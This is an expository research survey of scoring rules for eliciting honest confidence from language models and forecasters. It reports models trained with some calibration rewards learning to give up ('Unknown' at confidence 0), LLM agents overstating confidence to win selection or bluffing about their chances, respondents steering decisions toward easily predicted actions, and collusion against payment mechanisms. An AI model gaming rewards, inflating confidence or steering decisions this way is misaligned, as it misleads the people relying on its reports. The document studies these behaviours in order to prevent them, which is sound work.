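| Brier-log hybrid | 61.1% | 40.0% | 19.2% | 33.1% | 31.7% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
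| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Squared error only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Logarithmic score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Without a reward for correctness, the model stopped giving right answers altogether. Adding a penalty of twice the squared error to the correctness reward lowered accuracy on modified HotpotQA by 16% on the easy questions and 54% on the hard ones, compared with rewarding correctness alone. The logarithmic reward did more harm, as the theory predicts. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with confidence 0. Scaling the logarithmic score down to the safe weight restored accuracy to within a point of that achieved by rewarding correctness alone on most test sets, including all of modified HotpotQA and DeepMath.

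The theory doesn't directly explain why both unsafe rewards wiped out accuracy on DeepMath but barely changed it on most of BigMath. One possible reason is that a model in training may be poor at telling which questions it will get right, so its average accuracy determines whether attempts are worthwhile. When rewarded for correctness alone, the model was right about 45% of the time on DeepMath and 42% on modified HotpotQA. Both figures are below the thresholds of 50% and 65% at which honest attempts become worthwhile under the two unsafe rewards. The unsafe rewards did little harm on BigMath and ordinary HotpotQA, where the model was right about 68% and 66% of the time. Four datasets are too few to confirm this explanation, and Tan and colleagues leave the exact conditions for future work.

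The average can't be the whole explanation, because Damani and colleagues also included questions with missing evidence when they trained their model with the logarithmic reward. They suspect that hacking depends on the data and model size, and their model was more than twice as large. Exploration may matter too. Training can reinforce giving up only if the model sometimes does so, and the prompt in the guessing game suggested it.

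Accuracy can also fail to show how often a model gives up. If the model stops attempting questions it would have got wrong anyway, its accuracy doesn't change, but it no longer gets practice on them.

The hybrid reward meets both conditions, but on DeepMath, accuracy on the easy questions was 20 points lower than with a reward for correctness alone. The conditions ensure that a model can't gain by failing, but not that training will find the best answers. When the chance of success is low, the hybrid gives only about half as much reward as correctness minus the squared error, which may be too little for the model to learn from.

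Tan and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on DeepMath and modified HotpotQA, and Google's Gemma 4 E2B on modified HotpotQA. They report that the results largely agree with their theory.

### Keeping the two rewards apart

A developer can try to stop the confidence score from influencing the answer instead of balancing the two rewards. Damani and colleagues took the model they had already trained on correctness and trained it further on the squared error alone. Accuracy fell to zero when they applied this reward to the whole response. When they applied it only to the analysis and the confidence, leaving out the reasoning and the answer, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and the calibration error was 0.08.

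However, the ranking figure was only 0.53, so the model could hardly tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The model's squared error of 0.24 is what it would get by stating its average accuracy as its confidence every time. Damani and colleagues suggest that a model already trained on correctness may be a poor starting point, and that learning to answer and to state confidence together may help with both.

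The separate classifier removes the link more completely, because the confidence score doesn't affect the answering model's reward. It matched or nearly matched the joint reward on the subjects used in training, but after the HotpotQA training it was less well calibrated than the jointly trained model on other subjects. It also requires training and running a second large model.

Zhengzhao Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, warn that training on calibration alone can reduce accuracy. Tan and colleagues describe the Ma team's reward for confidence as the negative of the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy, and object that it isn't a proper scoring rule. Without smoothing, it would amount to the linear rule, which rewards the most extreme report. Smoothing makes the problem much smaller. For example, if the measure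 were the share of eight attempts that succeeded, a model with a 70% chance of being right would do best to report 75%.

Another option is to drop the stated confidence and reward abstention. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. When they then told the model not to abstain and asked for its confidence, the calibration error was 0.31. The reward had trained it only to judge whether its chance of being right was above or below 50%.

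### Which questions about a task can be rewarded

Pęski and Stewart ask, in general, when an asker can pay someone to report a belief about their own choice without changing that choice. They require that the honest report be the only best one and that adding the question not change which choices are best in the task.

The asker can always meet this standard by asking what the respondent expects to earn from the task, or how much less that is than the best choice would have earned. A suitable payment for the report rises with the expected earnings from the task, so both payments favour the same choice. The asker may also rescale the question differently for each choice. Pęski and Stewart show, under mild assumptions, that no other questions meet the standard when a task pays for picking the one right answer.

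A language model can be rewarded for honestly reporting how likely its answer is to be right without distorting the answer, if the answer itself is rewarded 1 when right and 0 when wrong. This works because the probability it reports is exactly the reward it expects for the answer. The same question can distort a task that is scored differently. Suppose someone has to guess a number that is 0 with a probability of 60% and 100 otherwise, and is penalized by the squared distance from the truth. The best guess is 40, which is certain to be at least 40 away from the truth. If she is also rewarded more the surer she is of being within three points, she has a reason to guess 0, which has a 60% chance of being right.

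Partial credit causes a similar problem for language models. The reward from Damani and colleagues extends naturally to u − (u − q)², where u is the mark, between 0 and 1, and q is the model's stated expectation of it. But this reward penalises uncertainty about the mark. With honest reports, an answer sure to get half marks would earn 0.50, while one with a 60% chance of full marks and a 40% chance of none would earn 0.36 on average, despite its higher expected mark. A reward of 2qu − q² avoids this. It matches the first reward when every mark is 0 or 1, and an honest report earns the square of the expected mark on average, so the two answers earn 0.25 and 0.36.

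A model can also give several answers, each with its own confidence. Tan and colleagues trace this idea to a 1966 paper by Emir Shuford and colleagues, who add a constant reward if the right answer is among those listed. Suppose the model lists a fixed number of answers, only one of which can be right. Its reward is 1 if the right answer is on the list and 0 otherwise, minus the sum of the squared errors of its confidences. If the model reports its confidences honestly, its expected reward is the sum of the squared probabilities of the listed answers, so it does best to list the most likely ones.

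Tests with many questions give the asker a little more freedom. If each right answer earns the same amount, the asker can reward an honest estimate of how much the score will improve from one part of the test to the next, but not an honest estimate of the probability that the score will exceed a cut-off. A candidate might raise that probability by choosing answers that are unlikely to be wrong together, even if each is slightly less likely to be right.

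Experimenters often ask questions that fail the standard. Pęski and Stewart point to a well-known study by Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund, in which people did arithmetic in groups of four and could earn a bonus by guessing their own rank. In one treatment, only the top scorer was paid for the arithmetic. Someone with little hope of winning could do badly on purpose, guess that she came last, and collect the bonus.

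## Overstating confidence in order to be selected

Some AI systems give one task to several language models and use each model's stated confidence to decide which work to use. The coordinating program might pass on only the two most confident answers, or give the most confident models more computing time or more weight in the final decision. If being selected earns a model a fee or a share of the credit, the model has an incentive to overstate its confidence. Training it to judge its own answers better doesn't remove that incentive, because even a model with an exact estimate of its chance of being right can gain by reporting a higher one.

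### Small lies for a fixed benefit

Suppose the asker selects the respondents with the highest reports and pays everyone, selected or not, a quadratic score multiplied by a weight η. One respondent's belief is slightly too low for selection, which would bring it a benefit b. Overstating its confidence by d lowers its expected score by ηd², the usual squared loss times the weight. If the overstatement is just large enough to cross the cutoff, the respondent gains the whole of b. Lying therefore pays whenever

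b > ηd²

For example, let η be 1 and b be 0.01, a hundredth of the highest possible score. A respondent can then gain by overstating its confidence by up to 0.10. If its belief is 0.62 and the cutoff is 0.70, reporting just over 0.70 loses it 0.0064 but gains it 0.01. If the respondent it displaces was honest, the asker gets an answer that is eight percentage points less likely to be right.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this threshold manipulation and prove in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* that no finite weight prevents it. A tiny lie can bring the whole benefit, as it can when a cutoff picks the follow-up question. In the example, limiting lies to 0.01 requires a weight of 100. Respondents just above the cutoff also have a reason to exaggerate if they expect those below it to do so, much as in forecasting contests with a single prize.

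### Subtracting the benefit

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) removes the incentive by charging the respondent for any benefit its report brings. In the paper's example, a mayor must choose between holding a ceremony in the park and renting a banquet hall, and asks a weather forecaster for the probability of rain. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a kickback if the mayor rents it. Suppose she rents the hall if the forecast is at least 40%, the kickback is worth 0.05, and the forecaster believes the probability of rain is 25%. Under the quadratic rule alone, reporting 40% instead of 25% lowers his expected score by 0.0225 but earns him the 0.05 kickback.

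Under Boutilier's compensation rule, the mayor pays the quadratic score but deducts 0.05 if she rents the hall. The deduction cancels the kickback, leaving the forecaster with just the quadratic score, so he again does best by answering honestly. Boutilier proves that every payment that rewards honesty in this setting is a proper score minus the benefit. The respondent cares about the sum of payment and benefit, so that sum has to be a proper score.

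The mayor can keep the 40% threshold secret, as long as she promises to deduct the kickback if she rents the hall. Secrecy without the deduction isn't enough, because a forecaster who thinks he is probably close to the threshold still gains on average by exaggerating.

Experts may refuse to take part on these terms. If the kickback were worth 5, the forecaster could expect a total of at most 1 by giving a forecast, but he would keep all 5 if he stayed silent and the mayor rented the hall anyway. She can prevent this by adding 4.25 to every payment, so that an honest forecaster always expects a total of at least 5. But she then pays him at least 5 on average whenever she chooses the park. Boutilier therefore recommends asking experts who have little at stake, who want the same decisions as the asker, or whom the asker can require to answer.

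The asker also has to know the size of the benefit. If she knows the benefit of each decision only to within a range of width δ and always deducts the midpoint, a lie can gain the respondent at most δ. Under a quadratic score with weight η, lies larger than √(δ/η) then never pay. An uncertainty of 0.01 can therefore do as much harm as an uncompensated benefit of 0.01. (Boutilier also derives limits for scores whose penalty is at least proportional to the size of the lie at every belief. No such score exists, because the slope of the curve G would have to rise by a fixed amount between any two beliefs, however close together, and would become infinite.)

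Only lies that cross the cutoff change the decision, so Boutilier suggests making the curve bend most sharply at the cutoff. For example, if the cutoff is 0.5, the asker can pay half the quadratic score, plus half a point if the outcome that the respondent called more likely occurs. If the respondent's true belief is a distance d from the cutoff, reporting a probability just across it lowers their expected payment by d + d²/2. A benefit of 0.01 then makes lying worthwhile only if their belief is within about 0.01 of the cutoff, instead of 0.10.

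Another option is to select at random, with a chance that rises smoothly with the report. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) allows for this in a model of an AI agent that needs approval to act on its own. If the chance of approval equals the stated confidence and approval is worth 0.01, the best report under a quadratic score is only 0.005 above the belief. But almost every respondent now exaggerates a little, and the asker sometimes approves the wrong ones.

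### Charging for the place taken

When the asker selects the highest reports, the cutoff depends on what the other respondents report, so the asker can't design the score around it in advance. Zhou and colleagues propose the Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism, which creates a penalty at the cutoff wherever it falls.

The mechanism starts with Boutilier's deduction, which cancels the benefit of selection. It then gives each selected respondent a stake in the quality of the selection. Each place has a value v, for example 1 for first and 0.63 for second, and a selected respondent earns v if its answer is right.

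In return, the respondent pays for the loss it imposes on the others. The asker multiplies each other respondent's report by the value of that respondent's place and adds up the results. The charge is the highest total the others could have reached without this respondent, minus the total they reach with it. Economists call this a Clarke pivot charge. With only one place, it works like an auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid.

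Suppose a respondent with a belief of 0.50 could take second place from another that reports 0.60. The credit for a right answer is worth 0.63 × 0.50 = 0.315 on average, and the charge is 0.63 × 0.60 = 0.378, so taking the place loses 0.063. In general, a respondent whose belief is d below the cutoff loses vd by crossing it, on top of the quadratic loss. Close to the cutoff, vd is much larger than the quadratic loss.

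The table shows what this respondent gains by reporting just over 0.60, if selection is worth 1 and the quadratic score has weight 1.

| Payment | Gain from the lie |
|---|---|
| Benefit of selection only | 1.000 |
| Benefit and quadratic score | 0.990 |
| Benefit, compensation and quadratic score | −0.010 |
| Full mechanism | −0.073 |

With only the credit and the charge, a respondent earns the same from every report that leads to the same selection, so no single report is best. In one of Zhou and colleagues' cases, a respondent with a belief of 0.165 did equally well with any report from 0.01 to 0.36. Adding the quadratic score makes the true belief the only best report.

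Checking every answer may be expensive, so the asker audits each one with a fixed probability ε. After an audit, it divides the credit and the score by ε, the same inverse-probability weighting that made chains of questions honest. It has to audit unselected answers too, and the reports must not affect which answers it audits. Altogether, a selected respondent receives

−b − charge + [v·y + η·S(q, y)]/ε

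where q is its report and y is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The asker pays the last term only after an audit. For unselected respondents, b, v and the charge are all zero.

Zhou and colleagues prove that honesty is a respondent's only best report, whatever the others report, and that misreporting by d lowers its expected reward by at least ηd². Apart from the score, this expected reward is the total value of the selection minus an amount the respondent can't influence. In that total, the respondent's own answer counts at its true belief and the other answers count at their reported values. The asker maximises this total when the respondent reports honestly.

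The theorem assumes that the answers are fixed before anyone reports, that the value of a selection is the sum of its members' values, and that the asker knows b exactly. Every answer must have a positive chance of an audit that reveals the truth. Respondents must care only about their expected payoff in the current round.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that compensation and a quadratic score are already enough for honesty under the same assumptions. The credit and the charge help when respondents make mistakes, because they increase the loss from lies that change the selection. The smallest loss from such a lie averaged 0.65 under the full mechanism across the team's web-retrieval cases, compared with 0.34 under compensation alone.

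When the team added random errors to a program's payoff estimates, the program's reports changed the selection in 11.2% of cases under the full mechanism and 18.6% under compensation alone. Matching the full mechanism's rate with compensation alone took about eight times the score weight, which multiplies the variance of the score payments by about 64.

### What language models reported

Zhou and colleagues tested language models on 200 web-retrieval queries. Each query had six agents, two each of Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the system selected the two with the highest reports. After each agent had found its material and stated a first confidence, the researchers described a payoff in the prompt and asked for a final report. Selection was worth 1, and the quadratic score had a weight of 1.

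For comparison, they asked for the confidence again without mentioning a payoff. This control matters because confidence can rise without any reward. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), agents grew more confident as they debated, by 10.5 points when the final answer was wrong and 5.5 when it was right.

Compared with the neutral prompt, a prompt that rewarded only selection raised stated confidence by 0.218 on average (95% confidence interval 0.196 to 0.249). Of the agents that started below the cutoff, 95.8% crossed it. Adding the quadratic score reduced the average rise to 0.070 and the share that crossed to 51.6%.

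With these payoffs, even the largest possible lie loses an agent no more than it gains from being selected, so every agent below the cutoff could have gained by overstating its confidence enough to cross it. The quadratic score thus made the models more honest than the payoffs warranted. The models may not have computed the payoffs correctly, or they may have treated the scoring rule as an instruction to be honest.

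In a second experiment, the models had a tool that listed the expected payoff of every permitted report but didn't point out the best one.

| Payment | Average distance from first confidence | Crossed the cutoff | Same selection as honest reports | Chose a best-paying report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic score only | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0.0% | 78.3% |
| Compensation and quadratic score | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% | 93.7% |
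| Full mechanism | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% | 86.7% |

The full mechanism had slightly fewer crossings, but compensation alone led to the honest selection more often, by 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 12.5). In both cases, a model only had to find the largest number in a list. Zhou and colleagues didn't test either payment without the tool, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would report honestly after just reading the rules.

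The models read about the payoffs in a prompt but were not trained on them. Training could reinforce profitable lies that a model wouldn't work out from a description, but a developer who controls the whole training reward can avoid rewarding the model for being selected.

Zhou and colleagues also used a program to find the report that maximized each agent's payoff, assuming that the others were honest. With only the quadratic score, the selection never matched the one based on honest reports, and retrieval quality was 0.328 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.452 under the full mechanism and 0.453 with honest reports.

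DeepSeek's beliefs were the most accurate, with a squared error of 0.14, compared with more than 0.5 for both Qwen models. But its highest-reward reports under the quadratic score were the furthest from its beliefs, by 0.67 on average, compared with about 0.2 for the others. Zhou and colleagues caution that this distance depends on how far a belief is from the cutoff, so the larger distance doesn't show that DeepSeek is more inclined to lie.

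Models also exaggerate when they have no rivals. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) study an agent that earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task, whether or not it succeeds. There is no scoring rule, so the agent risks only its reputation. They prove that honest reporting can't be an equilibrium in their two-round game. If users expected honesty, they would blame every failure on bad luck, so the agent could bluff without harming its reputation.

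They then put a language model in the agent's position and told it its true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail, and low confidence on fewer than 2% of those it would probably complete. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, where it had to judge its own chances, its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.096 outside the game and 0.192 inside it. Among answers given with at least 90% confidence, accuracy fell from 86.8% outside the game to 74.0% inside it.

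### Misjudged benefits, audits and collusion

A small error in the assumed benefit of selection brings much of the problem back. If selection is worth 1 and the asker deducts 0.95, a benefit of 0.05 remains. Under compensation alone, lies of up to √0.05, or 0.22, still benefit the respondent. Under the full mechanism, a lie of size d that crosses the cutoff for second place loses the respondent 0.63d + d², so only lies of up to 0.07 do.

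In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, a 5% error reduced the share of selections that matched the honest selection from 100% to about 15% under compensation alone, and to 46.5% under the full mechanism. Neither payment covers benefits the asker can't see, such as publicity or future business.

Rare audits make payments vary more. Auditing one answer in ten multiplied the variance of payments by 15 in the web-retrieval task and by 30 in a second task, in which six specialists diagnosed database faults. With six agents, about 53% of rounds have no audit. The average payoffs don't change, but honesty may no longer be the best strategy for a respondent that dislikes risk.

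An audit must also be independent of the report it checks. If the auditor is itself a language model that reads the respondent's argument, a persuasive argument may influence the verdict. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, shows that honesty remains the best policy if it earns more than any lie by a margin greater than

D + 2Lε

Here D is the respondent's outside interest in the decision, L is how strongly the payment depends on the verdict, and ε is now the largest change the report can make to the probability of any verdict. If L is 1 and a report can change that probability by five percentage points, the required margin rises by 0.10. Higher payments can outweigh an outside interest, but they don't help against influence over the verdict, because L rises in proportion to the payments.

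Collusion can defeat the charge, a problem that Zhou and colleagues leave for future work. In the example with two places, the charge for second place is 0.63 times the highest unselected report. If the respondent that made this report understates its confidence by 0.10 and still has the highest unselected report, its score falls by 0.01 but the charge for second place falls by 0.063, so a company that runs both respondents would gain.

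## When a prediction changes the decision or the event it is about

Boutilier's weather forecaster could influence where the mayor held her ceremony, but not whether it rained. In many decisions, the asker wants to know the outcome of each possible action but sees only the outcome of the action it takes. A respondent then has a reason to lie even without a kickback, because its forecasts determine which action the asker takes and therefore which forecast is scored. Some forecasts also change the probability of the event they describe.

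### Making the better action look worse

Suppose an asker can take action A or action B and wants the one more likely to succeed. The respondent believes that A has a 0.6 probability of success and B has a 0.1 probability. The asker takes the action with the higher forecast and pays the respondent the quadratic score for that forecast alone.

If the respondent is honest, the asker takes A. The expected squared error is 0.24, so the respondent expects a score of 0.76. If it says that A has only a 5% chance, the asker takes B. The expected squared error is then 0.09, so the respondent expects 0.91. The false forecast about A is never scored, because the asker never tries A. The lie lowers the asker's chance of success from 60% to 10%.

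The respondent prefers B because B's failure is easier to predict than A's success. Any strictly proper rule that treats success and failure alike rewards the respondent for steering the asker to the worse of two actions whenever the actions' chances of success add up to less than 1. The danger is therefore greatest when every option will probably fail.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that if the asker always takes the action with the best forecast, no rule that treats all outcomes alike can reliably reward a single respondent for honesty (recounted in Hudson, *Joint Scoring Rules*, 2025).

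Paying only for improvements doesn't help. Robin Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999, with a separate prediction market for each action and no payments in the markets for untaken actions. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, give the example of a company that will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar has only a 1/3 chance. If she corrects only the solar forecast, the company invests in wind, and she earns nothing because she hasn't improved the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind is certain to fail, the company invests in solar, and she expects to earn 2/9 of a point for her correction.

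### Paying more for success

An asker who knows which outcome it wants can pay more for that outcome. Othman and Sandholm's rule pays 2q − q² if the action succeeds and −q² if it fails, where q is the reported probability of success. An honest respondent with belief p expects to receive p². If it believes A has a 0.6 chance of success and B has a 0.1 chance, it expects 0.36 if the asker takes A and 0.01 if the asker takes B, so it prefers that the asker take A. Damani and colleagues later used the same formula, written as correctness minus squared error, as a reward for training language models.

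The respondent still has no reason to be honest about B, as long as its forecast for B stays below its forecast for A. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, call a rule like this quasi-strictly proper. The respondent must forecast honestly for the actions the asker might take to maximize its expected score, but false forecasts about the other actions may not lower that score.

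Chen and Kash extend the payment to actions with more than two outcomes. The asker gives each outcome a value u of zero or more, calculates each action's expected value U from the forecast, takes the action with the highest U and pays 2Uu − U². They describe this rule as quasi-strictly proper too, but with three or more outcomes it doesn't meet their definition, because the payment depends on the forecast only through U. Suppose the best action will earn $0 or $100 with equal chances. A respondent who says that $0, $50 and $100 are equally likely gets the same payment as one who reports the true chances, because both forecasts have an expected value of $50.

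In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer model an expert who recommends an action and forecasts its outcome, and an asker who always follows the recommendation. They prove that if a payment rule never makes a bad recommendation more profitable than a good one, it can strictly reward honesty about the outcome's expected value, but not about its variance or the probability of a particular outcome.

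This is because two actions with the same expected value must earn the expert the same honest expected score, G. Otherwise he would recommend the higher-scoring one even when it was slightly worse for the asker. G is therefore constant across all forecasts with the same expected value, and where it is constant, misreporting does not lower his expected score. If the asker rewards accuracy about anything other than the expected value, the expert gains by recommending actions that are easy to predict. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, recommending an action that is certain to produce a bad outcome earns him 1 under a quadratic rule, while recommending the best action, which has m equally likely outcomes, earns him 1/m.

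They show that every proper rule of this kind amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the asker's project. Under Othman and Sandholm's rule, an expert who reports q buys 2q shares for a total of q², and each share is worth 1 if the action succeeds. The price per share rises as the expert buys, and at each point it is half the number of shares already bought. An expert who thinks success is 60% likely therefore stops at 1.2 shares, when the price reaches 0.6, having paid 0.36 for shares worth 0.72 on average.

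With several experts, the asker must not let anyone hold a negative number of shares, because an expert who profits from failure has a reason to recommend bad actions. This rules out the usual market payment for lowering an overoptimistic forecast. Selling shares also requires the asker to put a value on every outcome in advance, which Hudson considers difficult in general. The sale can fail altogether if the outcome changes what the asker values or what it can report.

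### Taking every action some of the time

An asker can get honest forecasts about every action, without valuing any outcomes, if it is willing to choose the action at random. A decision rule is the asker's method of turning forecasts into an action, and Chen and Kash describe all the proper scoring rules for any decision rule. The simplest strictly proper version divides an ordinary strictly proper score by the probability of choosing the action that was taken, as inverse-probability weighting does for follow-up questions.

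Suppose the asker takes the action with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. Dividing the score by the probability of the action taken cancels these odds, so an honest respondent expects 0.76 + 0.91 = 1.67, whichever action has the higher forecast. Reporting a 5% chance for A would now lower the respondent's expected payment by 0.55², or about 0.30.

To get honest answers, the asker must sometimes take the wrong action, so its chance of success is 55% instead of the 60% it would have if it always took A. Taking B only once in a thousand times would reduce the loss to 0.05 percentage points, but the asker would then have to multiply the score for B by 1,000.

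Chen, Kash and colleagues show that strict properness requires the asker to give every action a nonzero chance, so the asker can never be sure of taking the action it has just learned is best. Hudson doubts that a human asker could commit to taking very bad actions at random, or would know the exact odds. In machine learning, the smaller these odds are, the more training data the developer needs.

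Decision markets need the same division. Othman and Sandholm's payment works for one respondent but not for traders who earn the new forecast's score minus the old one's. Suppose the market gives two actions chances of 0.8 and 0.3, and a trader believes the true chances are 0.8 and 0.75. If she corrects the second forecast to 0.75, the asker takes the first action and she earns nothing. If she raises it to 0.81, the asker takes the second action and she expects to earn 0.199, though Chen and Kash put the gain at about 0.15. Later traders who share her beliefs gain nothing by correcting her, so the market can get stuck on the worse action.

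If the asker divides both scores by the probability of the action taken, the old forecast's expected score no longer depends on what the trader reports, and she again does best on that trade by reporting honestly. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) used strictly proper decision scoring rules to pay simulated learning agents who each held part of the information needed for a choice. These payments enabled the agents to learn the task.

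### Scoring two respondents against each other

Hudson's solution lets the asker take the best action every time without putting a value on outcomes. The asker scores the respondents with any strictly proper rule that treats outcomes alike, and each respondent receives its own score minus the average score of the others. With two respondents, the amounts they receive always add up to zero.

If both respondents are honest about A and B, each expects a net score of 0 whichever action the asker takes. B is still easier to predict, but choosing it raises both scores equally, so neither respondent has a reason to steer the asker towards it.

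They also can't settle on the same lie, because either one would gain by telling the truth. Suppose Hudson's asker considers only the most favourable forecast for each action. If A's true chance is 60% but both respondents say 5%, either one can report 60% instead, which makes the asker take A, and win 0.30 from the other. If B's true chance is 10% but both say 90%, either one can report 10% instead. The asker still takes B because of the other's forecast, and the honest respondent wins 0.64.

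Hudson proves that when two or more respondents all know the true probabilities, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no respondent can gain by misreporting if the others are honest. In every equilibrium, the asker takes the best action and every respondent gives an honest forecast for that action.

Forecasts for untaken actions can still be false, but large errors are risky. If B's true chance were 50% and one respondent said 10%, the other could win 0.15 by reporting 61%, which would make the asker take B.

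An asker may not want to ignore the less favourable forecasts. If it judges actions by their expected value, it can average two respondents' forecasts instead, and the guarantee still holds. With three respondents, averaging can fail. Suppose action A has a 60% chance of success and action B has a 55% chance, and all three respondents are honest about B but say that A is certain to fail. If one of them switches to 100% for A and 0% for B, the averages are only 33% for A and 37% for B, so the asker still takes B, and no respondent can expose the lie alone. Hudson's 2024 preprint suggests occasionally leaving one randomly chosen respondent out of the average.

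Hudson also proves that this is the only form of scoring that works among rules that treat all outcomes alike, all actions alike and all respondents alike. Any such rule that is quasi-strictly proper with some decision rule must give each respondent its own score minus the average of the others' scores, apart from an amount that depends only on the others' reports. A developer is therefore unlikely to create the right incentive by accident.

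The zero expected score also makes it safe to ask a chain of questions, because no follow-up gives a respondent a higher expected score than any other. The asker can split a long list of actions in half, ask which half is better, and repeat with the better half. This takes ten comparisons for 1,024 actions. The asker can also have a separate respondent predict the winner, then compare that action with all the others.

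### Unequal knowledge and shared earnings

The guarantee depends on the respondents being equally well informed. Suppose the first respondent knows that A has a 60% chance and B a 10% chance, while the second honestly but mistakenly reports 50% for A and 55% for B. If the first respondent is also honest, the asker takes A and the first respondent wins 0.01. If the first respondent instead says that A is certain to fail, the asker takes B, where the second respondent's forecast is badly wrong, and the first wins 0.20. This works whether the asker averages the forecasts or considers only the most favourable ones. A better-informed respondent can therefore gain by steering the asker towards the action its rival understands least.

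Hudson names unequal knowledge as a topic for future work and considers it less of a concern when both forecasts come from the same model.

Collusion can encourage honest reports or remove the incentive for them. In the 2024 preprint, Hudson proves that averaging works for any number of respondents if groups of them can coordinate their reports whenever this benefits some members and harms none. In the example with three respondents, two can together expose the lie about A and each win 0.18 from the third. But if all the respondents pool their earnings, the total is always 0, so they lose nothing by lying. A tiny outside interest in the decision could then determine what they report.

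Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and the asker favoured actions with a higher predicted value. The training method accounted for how each change in the forecasts would affect the asker's choice, so the model could learn to influence that choice.

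Under ordinary scoring, the model became most accurate about the actions the asker took, but its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply. The asker's results stopped improving early. When Hudson scored the model against a copy of itself, accuracy and the asker's results both kept improving, and the differences from ordinary scoring were statistically significant.

In a second experiment, Hudson started with a model that had already learned to steer. One version of joint scoring randomly switched off parts of the network to generate two slightly different forecasts, then scored them against each other. This method removed the steering faster and more completely than training that ignored the model's influence. Scoring the model against an identical copy worked about as well as ignoring the influence, as expected, since the two methods adjust the model in nearly the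 same way. The results held when Hudson averaged forecasts, changed the scoring rule or used more than two respondents. However, they come from a toy problem in which a single model produced the competing forecasts, so they are weak evidence about respondents with very different information.

### Forecasts that change their own event

Sometimes the asker wants one forecast of what will happen, not one for each action. Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients with a predicted risk of death above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No forecast can be accurate, because a report above 70% brings the risk down to 20% and any other report leaves it at 90%. The forecaster gets the best score by reporting exactly 70%, and the patients don't get the care they need.

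The unit could ask for two forecasts of the risk of death, one with extra care and one without. A single forecaster would then score better by falsely claiming that extra care raises the risk above 90%, because the unit would withhold it, and a death rate of 90% is easier to predict than one of 20%. Two equally informed forecasters scored against each other would have no reason to make that claim.

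This solution requires a list of possible reactions to the forecast, but nobody can list everything a newspaper's readers might do after it publishes one. Suppose that after a report of r, the event has a probability of 0.2 + 0.4r. A report of 1/3 is then honest because it makes the probability 1/3. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call such a report a fixed point.

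The expected quadratic score, once the report's influence is included, works out at 0.8 − 0.2r². The best report is therefore 0.

| Report | True probability after the report | Error | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | **0.800** |
| 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.792 |
| 0.33 (honest) | 0.33 | 0 | 0.778 |
| 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.728 |

Under a smooth proper rule, the inaccuracy of a small lie barely lowers the expected score. Reporting slightly below the honest report also makes the event less likely and so easier to predict, which raises the expected score. Under the logarithmic rule, a report of 0 is far too risky, but the respondent still does best to report about 18%, when the true probability is 27%.

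More generally, let f(r) be the probability of the event after a report of r. Any best report strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

r − f(r) = f′(r) · G′(r)/G″(r)

The error equals the respondent's influence on the event times the slope of the curve G, divided by how sharply G bends. The error is zero only where the respondent has no influence or G is level. The quadratic and logarithmic curves are level only at 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best report between 0 and 1 is almost never honest, whichever smooth, strictly proper rule the asker uses.

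### How large the error can get

For the quadratic rule, Oesterheld and colleagues' bound on the error for a yes-or-no question is α|r − ½|, where r is the best report and α is the most that the probability can change per unit of change in the report. If α is below 1, the best report is also at most α/(1 − α) · |r − ½| away from the fixed point. The example reaches both limits. With α = 0.4 and a best report of 0, the error is 0.2 and the distance from the fixed point is 1/3.

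The error therefore cannot exceed α/2. If each 10-point change in the report moves the true probability by 2 points, the best report can be wrong by up to 10 points. In simulations with yes-or-no questions, the largest errors matched this bound for α up to 0.5. Above 0.5, the largest errors were smaller, because the event increasingly follows the report.

Oesterheld and colleagues also generated 1,000 random cases with five possible outcomes, of which 948 finished within the time limit. The error, measured as the straight-line distance between the reported and true probabilities, averaged 0.10 and exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of the cases. The average distance to the fixed point was 0.15.

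On yes-or-no questions, the asker can make the error as small as they like by choosing a curve G that bends sharply relative to its slope. If the slope is e^(kr), the error is at most α/k. In the example, k = 8 limits the error to 5 percentage points. The respondent then reports 42% when the true probability is 37%, instead of reporting 0% when it is 20%. With k = 40, the respondent reports 35% when the true probability is 34%.

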